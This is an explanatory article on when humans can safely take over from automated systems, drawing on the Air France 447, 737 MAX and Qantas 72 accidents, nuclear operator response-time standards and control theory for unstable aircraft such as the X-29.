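# Finding the level of automation at which humans can no longer safely take over

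## What taking over from an automated system requires

Automated systems fly aircraft, run power stations, steer cars and carry out long jobs on computers. In most of these settings, a person stays on hand in case the machine stops or goes wrong. A takeover happens when that person resumes a task, or control of a process, that the automated system was handling. Engineers and psychologists have long worried that the more work the machine does, the less able the person may be to take over. The practical problem is to find the level of automation at which a takeover stops being safe.

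Writers on the subject cite Air France flight 447 more often than any other accident. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, BEA, gives the sequence of events. The aeroplane was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The co-pilot who was flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up, reaching 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aeroplane climbed steeply and lost speed.

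A stall warning began at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aeroplane up, and recovering requires lowering the nose. The pilot flying instead selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. By the time the captain returned, at about 2:11:42, the aeroplane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings stop at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

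The aeroplane's machinery did not prevent a recovery. The engines responded to every command, the control surfaces moved as the pilots directed, and about a minute after the disconnection the three airspeed displays agreed again for a while. But the crew realistically had only a little under two of the four minutes, because BEA judged that by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew that understood its situation could perhaps have recovered the aeroplane. Recovery would have been by far the easiest in the first 46 seconds.

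### The steps of a takeover

To take over from an automated system, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide on a response, act, and stabilise the process. Each step makes a different demand on the person, and the crew of flight 447 did not meet most of these demands.

To notice a problem, a person needs a signal that stands out. The crew noticed the loss of the autopilot and reacted at once, because a visual and an audible warning alerted them to it. The false airspeed was far less conspicuous.

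Understanding requires information about the state of the process and enough knowledge to interpret it. The flight computers had already detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the flight-control mode. The second co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" eleven seconds in, but neither man ever identified the stall.

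Deciding what to do requires remembering a response and recognising that the symptoms call for it. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and all three pilots had practised it in a simulator during the latest training season. The real fault produced a stream of on-screen messages that the simulated one had not, and neither co-pilot called for the procedure.

Acting requires both manual skill and authority. A person can take over only if the machine accepts their commands and their colleagues accept that they are in control. The pilot flying moved his sidestick almost from stop to stop to control the roll, and BEA described his nose-up inputs as abrupt and excessive. At 2:11:37 the second co-pilot announced that he was taking the controls. The first co-pilot, who had been flying, took them back almost immediately without saying anything.

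Stabilising depends on feedback, and the feedback in this cockpit misled the crew. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct action, made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose up.

Each step takes time, but the steps need not come in that order. Pilots learn to steady the aeroplane first and diagnose the problem afterwards. BEA concluded that because the crew failed to steady the aeroplane, they could not diagnose the problem and therefore could not carry out the procedure.

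The three pilots alone don't explain all this, because other crews had made some of the same mistakes. BEA reviewed earlier flights that had lost airspeed readings in cruise and found that no crew had applied the emergency manoeuvre, and that nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those flights had stayed close to their paths anyway, so the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had considered the risk under control.

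### Stages, levels and degree of automation

Automation can increase in several ways, which affect a takeover differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each stage independently, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

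In intensive care, a pump can infuse a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure. If the equipment automates only the first stage, a sensor measures and displays the pressure, and a nurse does the rest. With the second stage added, software works out the trend and warns that the pressure will soon fall below a limit. With the third, it calculates a new infusion rate, and with the fourth, the pump changes the rate itself. If the pump fails, a nurse who has been choosing the rates all shift and leaving only the delivery to the motor knows what to set by hand, but a nurse whose pump has handled all four stages since the morning must first find out what the pressure is, why the rate has doubled, and whether that increase was right.

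Within a stage, the machine can also have more or less authority. The standard ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the next the computer offers a set of alternatives. Further up, the computer selects an action and starts it, and the levels differ in whether the human must approve it first or is only told afterward. On the pump, for example, the software could propose a rate and wait for the nurse to approve it, or it could change the rate and then display a note.

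Degree of automation is a single ranking in which a system places higher if it automates later stages or has more authority within a stage. Researchers find the ranking convenient, and a 2014 meta-analysis used it to pool experiments on what people do when automation fails. It works less well when a system is more automated in one respect and less in another. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) sets out a ten-level scale that shows the difficulty. At the seventh level, the computer alone generates the options and the human picks one. At the eighth, the human and computer generate options together and the computer picks, so the person regains part of one function but loses the other. Whether the eighth level is more automated than the seventh depends on which function matters more for the task, which the level number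 does not capture.

### Out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when he or she no longer follows the process closely enough to control it. The operator has lost situation awareness, which is knowledge of the current state of the process, what that state means and what will happen next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) follows an established definition under which losing any one of these three counts as a loss of situation awareness. The nurse, for example, might need to know that the infusion rate has doubled, that the patient is bleeding internally, and that the pump will soon reach its maximum. Kaber and Endsley measured the three by freezing a simulation at random moments and questioning the operator about it.

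Automation can hide these facts. In the example, the pump compensates for the bleeding, so the pressure on the screen stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this as automatic control "camouflaging" a failure. Kaber and Endsley cite a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine without the pilot noticing. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

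People also monitor a task less closely when it is automated. Gouraud and colleagues review an experiment in which non-pilots flew a simulator and had to catch faults in the engine display. They caught over 70 per cent when they handled that task by hand, but substantially fewer when it was automated and they had two other tasks to do. The rate did not drop for participants who only had to watch the automation, so people probably moved their attention to where it seemed more useful, which is sensible as long as the automation works.

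Flight 447 only partly fits this description. The co-pilots had been discussing the weather and had changed course two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so they seem to have been paying attention. The BEA put more weight on surprise, the displays, and what they had never practised.

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, centred her argument on practice. She began from the two jobs that automation leaves to the operator, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. The pilot's roll inputs on flight 447 look very much like those of such an operator. Knowledge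 also becomes harder to retrieve when it is seldom used.

Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Since automation tends to fail when something unusual is happening, taking over also requires more skill than the ordinary work did, but automation has removed the practice that would have built that skill. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as ones with very high responsibility "and very little to do".

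Bainbridge made an argument with some supporting studies but did not measure how much ability an operator loses at each level of automation. The Flight 447 accident supports at least the mechanism she described. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude, and BEA observed that manual flying at those altitudes had in effect ceased to exist.

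In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) generalized the problem as the automation conundrum. She argued that as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. This adds reliability to Bainbridge's account, because it implies that the less often a machine fails, the harder it is for operators to take over when it does. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a notice from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley tied the conundrum to systems that still need human oversight and intervention to succeed, so it does not apply to a machine that can bring itself to safety.

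Despite the conundrum, more automation can reduce accidents, even if operators get worse at taking over. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and the operator mishandles one takeover in ten, causing one accident every 10,000 hours. If the system improves until it fails once in 100,000 hours, but the operator deteriorates until half of all takeovers go wrong, there is one accident every 200,000 hours. Each takeover is five times as likely to go wrong, but accidents are twenty times rarer. Whether the trade-off is this favourable in a real system has to be measured.

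Researchers also dispute whether levels of automation predict anything useful outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control and reported that human-factors models did little to help predict performance in that setting. If they are right, a system's stated level of automation is a poor guide to whether its operators can take over, and finding out requires testing the system itself.

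### Three shapes the loss could take

Bainbridge and Endsley both say that people become less able to take over as automation increases. Neither says whether the decline is gradual or sudden, which matters a great deal to anyone choosing a level of automation.

People could lose the ability to take over gradually, with each addition to the machine's share of the work making failed takeovers somewhat more common. In that case no level is special, and the designer has to decide how much failure to accept. Alternatively, takeovers could succeed almost as often as before over a range of levels, until a small further increase in automation causes a large rise in failures. A designer who knows where this tipping point lies can stay below it.

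The third possibility is a sudden collapse during a single takeover. One difficulty worsens another until the person loses control, and removing the original cause does not restore it. BEA's account of flight 447 describes this kind of collapse. In the minute after the autopilot disconnected, the pilots' failure to understand the situation and the breakdown in their cooperation made each other worse. The crew did not regain control even when the airspeed readings recovered for a time. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and handled it safely, so a system prone to collapse may look manageable in most of its failures.

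The research aims to determine which of these shapes holds for a given system, and averages can mislead. For example, among nurses who each supervise several automatic pumps, one might cope with up to four and then fail outright, another with up to six, and a third with up to nine. Each nurse has a sharp limit, but a graph of their average failure rate against the number of pumps would rise gradually. A hospital that took this to mean that each nurse's performance declines gradually would set a number of pumps that some of its nurses cannot handle at all.

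## Stating what counts as a safe takeover

A hospital has to decide which takeovers count as safe before it can find how many pumps one nurse can safely supervise. A safe takeover brings the process to a stated safe condition before a stated deadline. Testers must also state which failure the person faces, who the person is, and what share of takeovers may fail. Two groups that set these criteria differently can test the same machine and reach opposite conclusions.

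### The failure, the person, the condition and the deadline

An announced failure, such as the autopilot disconnection on flight 447, comes with a warning, while a silent failure has to be discovered by the person. Either kind can bring complications that an easy test leaves out. At Salem Unit 2, an American nuclear plant, operators dealing with a coolant leak had to switch the emergency pumps to another source of water as a storage tank drained. In 1996 the plant's owner changed the procedure, assuming that operators would have 11.3 minutes for the switch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found too little evidence for that assumption in the hardest case, when a valve fails to close automatically. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews' trials had omitted the extra steps it required.

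The choice of person matters because results from a crew do not carry over to someone working alone. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) timed 24 teams of operators in a control-room simulator for *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*. Each recorded time was that of the first of the three or four team members to work out what to do. In a team of four, the chance that at least one member is better than average is about 94 per cent. The teams were also partway through a training course, so they probably expected something to go wrong.

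The definition of a safe takeover should describe the state of the process, because a person can have the controls while the process is still getting worse. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One in which the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control remained incomplete, and reactor power rose to an excessive level within about 40 seconds. A test that stopped timing at the operator's first action could count such a handover as a success. Beare and colleagues stopped timing at the first correct action, but they checked the rest of the response separately and found that the teams had omitted 33 of 614 required control operations, some of them minor housekeeping.

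A time limit for taking over is of little use unless everyone knows when the time starts. In 2008 the nuclear industry circulated a white paper on when a plant could rely on manual action, with many phrases such as "less than 30-minutes". In their comments, NRC staff (2008) repeatedly asked whether the minutes were counted from the start of the event or from the first indication of it. They also asked whether one figure was the minimum time operators must have or the maximum they could take before the plant lost its safety margin. Here, the time available runs from the first sign of trouble until nobody can prevent the harm any longer, and the time needed runs from the same moment until the person has the process under adequate control.

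### The average crew and the slowest crews

The share of takeovers allowed to fail can by itself determine whether human takeover is judged safe. Beare and colleagues compared their teams' times on ten simulated faults with a draft standard that set aside at least 5, 10 or 20 minutes for the operators' first response, depending on the type of event. If a plant could not provide that time, the designer had to automate the action. The group drafting the standard recommended judging by the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 out of 100 teams would have acted. Only half would have acted within the median time.

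| Simulated fault | Median | 95th percentile | Draft allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser tube leak | 75 s | 322 s | 300 s |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 387 s | 300 s |
| High radioactivity in cooling water | 112 s | 297 s | 300 s |
| Main steam relief valve failure | 89 s | 350 s | 600 s |
| Fuel element damage | 7 s | 22 s | 1,200 s |

The median team dealt with the condenser tube leak in a quarter of the time allowed, but the 95th percentile time was 22 seconds too long. If a plant had exactly 300 seconds to spare, a designer who looked only at the median would leave the job to the operators. All ten faults pass on the median, but at the 95th percentile two fail and a third passes by three seconds.

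Figures for the slowest crews are much less certain than medians. The slowest of the 21 teams with a recorded time for the tube leak took 299 seconds. The 322-second figure comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to all the times. For the loss of vacuum, they started the clock at the fault, before any alarm, so the 387 seconds include the time the teams took to notice that the generator's output was falling.

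Even the 95th percentile may be too lenient, because if the deadline is real, one team in 20 misses it. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, a history of how the regulator considered which operator actions to automate, the NRC assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early part of an emergency, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. One failure in 20 is five times the rate assumed for the operators. The NRC made these assumptions for a rough cost estimate whose uncertainties it called very large, so they can't replace measurement. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, the final report of the programme that produced the simulator data, proposed predicting the whole distribution of times to complete an action correctly. An engineer could then read off the share of failures for any deadline.

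### Finding the handovers that matter

A complex plant can hand control to a person in more ways than anyone can test. Hazard analysis narrows these down by starting from the harm and working back to the handovers that could cause it. Mascherona and colleagues at the consultancy Mott MacDonald applied this method to small modular reactors, which are newer and more compact nuclear plants. They defined an automation hazard as an inadequate transfer of responsibilities between machine and human, in either direction, that causes a temporary or permanent loss of control over radiological hazards.

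They distinguished five levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 2 the machine supplies alarms and analysis while the human decides. At level 3 the two share control, and the human steps in when a defined trigger occurs, such as a breached safety margin. At level 4 the machine runs the process under constant human supervision. At level 5 people make only strategic decisions, such as those about maintenance, and the machine makes all the others.

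Under this scheme, takeover is a problem only at levels 3 and 4, because those are the only levels where the human and the machine both control the process. At lower levels the human already has control, and at level 5 there is no human controller to take it. This covers control of the process as a whole but misses takeovers of individual tasks within it. For example, a level 2 operator who has relied on the machine's trend analysis for years must resume that analysis when the software fails, and may do it badly. Excluding level 5 is safe only if the machine can always reach a minimal-risk state, meaning one that needs no human help, such as a stopped vehicle.

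The engineers used a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives, then lists every control action and asks how it could be unsafe: if it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or incomplete. For handovers, the actions include watching for the triggers, requesting a takeover, taking control and giving it back. Among the unsafe handovers they found were these:

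- The machine misses a trigger, or stops checking for triggers before the takeover is complete.
- It requests a takeover only when the process has already entered a critical phase.
- The human sees the trigger but keeps watching instead of acting.
- The human takes over without knowing the current state of the process, or starts and does not finish.
- The human hands control back while a trigger is still present.
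- The machine fails to take control from a person who has become incapacitated.

Each item can become a test. In a trial of the late request, for example, the alarm would sound when the process is already close to its limit. The analysis also traces causes, such as a failed sensor, gaps in the software's training data, too much or too little trust in the machine, and a display that hides the trigger. It does not cover a particular plant or give failure rates.

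Mascherona and colleagues proposed a four-part test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The designer identifies and addresses the causes of inadequate handovers, applies recognised good practice, and adds safety margins and backup defences against unidentified causes. If necessary, the designer also calculates the probability of failure and compares it with a numerical limit. The test draws on the British rule that a plant must reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They add that the risk must also be tolerably low, since a plant can satisfy that rule while its risk is still fairly high. This added requirement makes it hard to judge a takeover without the numerical limit.

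### Fixed allowances for response time

Measuring every takeover is expensive, so engineers often assume a fixed response time, such as the ten seconds in rules for automated cars. The draft that Beare and colleagues tested was an early version of the American Nuclear Society's standard on operator response times, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The designer worked out how long the plant would take to exceed a design limit, then subtracted the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needed to take effect. The remaining time had to cover the fixed 5, 10 or 20 minutes plus at least 45 seconds for each control operation. A common fault requiring three operations needed 7 minutes and 15 seconds, including the fixed 5 minutes. According to the industry's white paper, the later standard allows at least a minute per operation.

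The argument for the longer allowances was that severe events put operators under more stress and rare events are less familiar to them. Beare and colleagues called the values "arbitrary", and the response times they measured did not follow the categories. The only event in the most severe category, fuel element damage, had the fastest response of the ten. Its 95th percentile was 22 seconds, while the allowance was 20 minutes. Operators responded quickly when alarms were clear and the response was simple and well known. The relief valve event took much longer because someone had to leave the main panel and read a recorder at the back. The simulator probably caused little real stress, so the study could not test the argument about stress.

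The source of the standard's numbers remained unclear in later years. In 1995 the NRC's expert advisers told it not to rely on the 1994 edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, because they could not review its technical basis. They repeated the concern in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating and validating the times, which brings it closer to measurement.

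The NRC used the 1984 edition of the standard to judge requests to replace automatic actions with manual ones, but having enough time to act was only one of its requirements. Under the standard, an operator may perform the action only if one mistake in one control operation would not push the plant past its design requirements. Reviewers also considered the route the operator would walk, the conditions there, the information available for diagnosis, and the time needed to recover from a credible error.

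Diagnosis is the hardest part to assign a fixed time. The 2008 white paper argued that if at least two separate alarms prompted the operators, diagnosis would take no longer than a single control operation. The NRC's staff doubted this because a real failure could set off a cascade of alarms and slow the operators.

In its flight-test guide, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the even more demanding assumption that after a failure the pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy forces on the controls. It therefore treated those forces as lasting no significant time. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

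### What the 737 MAX crews faced

MCAS, an automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX, lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. It acted in manual flight with the flaps up, when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later. When a sensor failed, the pilots had to take over control of the stabiliser from MCAS. After such failures, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

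*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares what Boeing assumed with what happened. According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing expected them to trim away the forces immediately and follow a memorised procedure, which included disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches and trimming by hand. It therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

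Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the stall warning, which vibrates the column, or the messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

The crews in service experienced all of these. On the Lion Air flight, the control column began to shake during take-off, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds once the flaps were up. Later it acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but only partly reversed the last few. A different crew had met the same fault on that aeroplane's previous flight. Their captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew then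 flew on with manual trim and landed.

The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, after MCAS had acted twice. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. With the electric trim disconnected, they could correct the setting only by turning the trim wheel by hand. The flight recorder data shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

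None of the three crews carried out the full procedure as soon as the stabiliser first moved. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and recommended that the FAA make manufacturers account for every alert that a failure could produce. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports. Three flights are too few to give a failure rate, but they are enough to reject an assumption that crews will respond immediately.

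The Ethiopian flight also shows why a criterion should specify the condition the process must reach. The crew apparently completed the central step of the procedure, but the aeroplane was still out of trim. A fair test of the assumption about strength would have measured the force needed to turn the trim wheel at the speed and stabiliser setting the crew had reached.

### A criterion to copy

The following criterion is for the blood-pressure pump described earlier. The numbers are invented, and a hospital would replace them with its own.

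> The pump's controller freezes at its current infusion rate while the patient's blood pressure is falling, and no alarm reports the fault. One qualified intensive-care nurse, working alone, must take over. The nurse is five hours into a shift spent supervising four such pumps and does not know beforehand that a failure will occur. The test includes every other alarm and duty the nurse would face on the ward at that moment. The clock starts when the pressure first leaves the prescribed range. The nurse must bring the pressure back into range by hand within six minutes, two minutes before lasting harm would begin, and keep it there for another five minutes. A takeover fails if the nurse misses the deadline, lets the pressure leave the range again during those five minutes, or never notices the fault. This level of automation is acceptable only if no more than one such takeover in 100 fails.

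## Functions that put takeover beyond any human

Testing nurses against the pump criterion makes sense only if an alert, well-practised nurse could meet it. For some functions nobody could, and a designer can often work this out before running a trial. The process may move too fast for anyone to correct, the person's commands may not take effect, or only the automation may have the information or tools the job requires. More practice wouldn't help in any of these cases, so the designer has to change the function or find a fallback other than a person.

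### Processes that move too fast

Most people can balance a broomstick upright on one hand, but nobody can balance a pencil that way, because it topples too fast for the hand to correct. Both are unstable, which means a small error grows unless something keeps correcting it.

*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) described a way to find where a person reaches this limit. The task is essentially to keep a marker in the middle of a screen with a control stick. The marker drifts away from the middle, moving faster the further it gets. The equipment makes the marker steadily more unstable until the person loses control. Jex and colleagues found that the instability at that moment depends mainly on the person's effective time delay, the lag between an error and the correction for it.

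Engineers write the marker's behaviour as λ/(s − λ). In ordinary notation, if x is the marker's distance from the middle and u is the operator's input, the marker moves at a speed of

dx/dt = λ(x + u)

where λ, measured per second, sets how unstable it is. Without any input, the error doubles every ln 2/λ seconds, or about 0.69/λ.

The simplest operator is a proportional controller, who always pushes back with K times the error. Because of the delay τ, the operator is responding to the error as it was τ seconds ago, so

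dx/dt = λ[x(t) − K·x(t − τ)]

K must be more than 1, or the push is weaker than the drift. If K is too large, the operator is still pushing after the marker has come back, and it swings from side to side further each time. The largest usable K is the one at which the swings neither grow nor shrink. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions:

K cos(ωτ) = 1 and λK sin(ωτ) = ω

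Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ)

Between zero and a right angle, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle, so the left side is more than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in that range only if λτ < 1. When λτ is 0.5, any K between 1 and about 2.5 keeps the marker under control. When λτ is 0.9, K must lie between 1 and about 1.17, so a slight misjudgement of K is enough to lose control. No value of K works once λτ reaches 1, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.4 doubling times.

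Some aeroplanes are unstable in this way. On the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, the lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so if the nose rose a little, the lift increased and pushed it up further. Stein (2003) gave the aircraft's instability as up to 6 per second and compared flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (Bosworth and Cox, 1989) gave a doubling time of about 0.15 seconds in the worst flight condition, which corresponds to a stick about a foot and a half long. Stein described the Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter, as about half as unstable as the X-29.

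| Aircraft and source | λ, per second | Doubling time | Delay at which λτ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-29, Stein | 6 | 0.12 s | 0.17 s |
| X-29, Bosworth and Cox | 4.6 | 0.15 s | 0.22 s |
| Gripen, Stein | about 3 | about 0.23 s | about 0.33 s |

With an illustrative pilot delay of 0.2 seconds, the X-29 would be just controllable on the NASA figure and uncontrollable on Stein's. The formula is only a guide, because a real pilot can also respond to how fast the nose is moving, which in theory raises the limit on λτ to about 1.4 for an aeroplane like this. But the control surfaces take time to move, and Stein's figures for the X-29's actuators imply roughly another 0.05 seconds of delay. Stein judged that a pilot could not be expected to manage without automatic help, "at least for very long".

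Staying just inside the limit is not enough, because gusts and small mistakes keep disturbing the aeroplane. Feedback reduces some disturbances only by amplifying others, and the more unstable the process, the more amplification there is in total. Stein calculated that even if the controller spreads this amplification evenly over all the frequencies it can handle, up to Ω, the disturbances grow by a factor of at least e^(πλ/Ω). He put Ω at 10 to 15 radians per second for a person, which gives a factor of 3.5 to 6.6 at the X-29's worst instability. For the aircraft's own control system, with an Ω of about 40, the factor is 1.6.

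Stein's rule of thumb for designers was that Ω should be at least ten times λ. By this rule, the shortest doubling time a person could comfortably handle is roughly half a second. Stein meant the rule for aircraft, so it is better used to decide which functions need a test than to decide whether a person can take them over. The X-29 broke the rule even with its computers. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption.

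A stable process can also be too fast for a person to take over. If harm follows the first sign of trouble within a few tenths of a second, a person has no time for even one correction. The same is true of trading software that places orders in milliseconds.

### Commands that have no effect

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it dived. The autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier, and the captain was already flying by hand. He pulled back on the sidestick within about a second, but this had no effect on the aeroplane's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The aeroplane dived again less than three minutes later, and his inputs had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The first dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The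 captain later told AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, "There are no warnings that say the airplane can maneuver violently on its own."

The A330's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. The sidestick has no mechanical connection to the elevators. The computers can also push the nose down on their own to prevent a stall, even when the autopilot is off. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), false readings of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) triggered this function.

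The aeroplane had three angle-of-attack sensors, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next average without comparing the sensors again. This filtered out a single false reading, but the ATSB concluded that on flight 72 a second one was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. It showed 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3, so the average jumped to about 26. Two functions responded, one moving the elevators 4 degrees and the other 6. The captain's stick could not change the pitch until the calculated angle fell below the functions' threshold.

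The captain had taken over from the autopilot, but another automated function still had more authority than he did. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, pilots had switches that could interrupt the automatic trim.

Whether flight 72 counts as a safe takeover depends on the condition for safety chosen beforehand. The aeroplane lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, and the captain then returned it to its altitude. ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely, partly because neither function could have caused such a dive close to the ground. The takeover succeeded if the condition is that the aeroplane is recovered, but probably no pilot could have ensured that nobody was seriously hurt. The elevators reached their furthest nose-down position in about the same second that the captain first pulled back on the stick, so some people might have been injured even if it had worked at once.

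A person can also lose control when the automation stops and the remaining manual controls are inadequate. In an aircraft, whether they are adequate can depend on the phase of flight. Stein noted that only electronic signals connect the pilot's stick to the main control surfaces on the Airbus A320. If those connections failed in cruise, the crew could keep flying and descend using a weak mechanical trim system. If they failed just before touchdown during an automatic landing, he thought the result could well be catastrophic.

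### Information and tools that only the machine has

Flight 72 also shows how much depends on what the crew can see. The faulty unit sent false airspeeds as well as false angles of attack. The crew dealt with the airspeeds easily because the captain's display was fluctuating while the first officer's and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those. He could not make the same comparison for the angle of attack because the A330, like most aircraft, did not display it to the pilots.

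The crew had time to use that information, because the first false angle appeared on the flight recorder 113 seconds before the dive. They could have pressed a button on the overhead panel to switch off the part of the unit that supplied air data, which would probably have removed the false readings. But that part's fault light did not come on, and its failure message appeared only half an hour after the dive. Meanwhile, the crew were receiving a stream of other alerts, most of them spurious.

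Only the computers could therefore choose which angle sensor to trust, although neither the speed required nor the controls would have prevented a person from doing so. A clear message and a procedure could have returned the task to the crew, and Airbus did issue a procedure once it knew about the fault. This makes missing information easier to fix than a process that moves too fast. Training alone would not have been enough, because the aeroplane did not display the reading the pilots needed.

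Tools can become unavailable in the same way. Fault messages prevented the crew from loading a satellite-guided approach into the flight computer, so they made a visual approach instead. The loss would have mattered much more in fog.

### Leaving the fallback to another machine

If no person can take over a function, a second machine might, which would seem to make human takeover unnecessary. Aircraft designers already build in such backups. Bosworth and Cox describe the X-29's control system as three digital channels, each with an analogue backup, designed to keep working after one sensor failure and remain safe after a second. Stein explains that a system that uses simple majority voting needs 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures, because the working channels have to outvote the failed ones.

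Redundant channels can make a system much less likely to fail. Stein wrote that even the best electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Suppose each of three channels fails independently once in 10,000 hours. The chance of at least two failing in the same hour is about three in 100 million. But if one failure in 100 comes from a design mistake that all three channels share, the chance of losing them together in a given hour is about one in a million, more than thirty times higher.

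Designers can reduce shared mistakes by making the channels different. The A320 used two brands of processor, with software written by different teams in different programming languages. These differences make voting harder, because healthy channels no longer produce identical outputs and the designer must decide how much disagreement to allow.

Spare channels also do not help if the rule for controlling the aircraft is wrong, because they only add copies of that rule. A prototype Gripen crashed on landing in February 1989, although it had three digital channels and three analogue backups. The investigation was unfinished when Stein discussed the crash later that year, but press reports suggested that the hardware had worked. They blamed the control rules, which became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough.

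On flight 72, two of the three data units worked correctly, but the false readings still got through. Using the middle of the three values would have ignored a single bad sensor, but the designers decided against it because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aeroplane flew slightly sideways, those two could both be wrong, and the middle value would be wrong too, even if the sensor on the left was correct. The rule they chose avoided that problem but let through two false readings 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and testing all missed this flaw.

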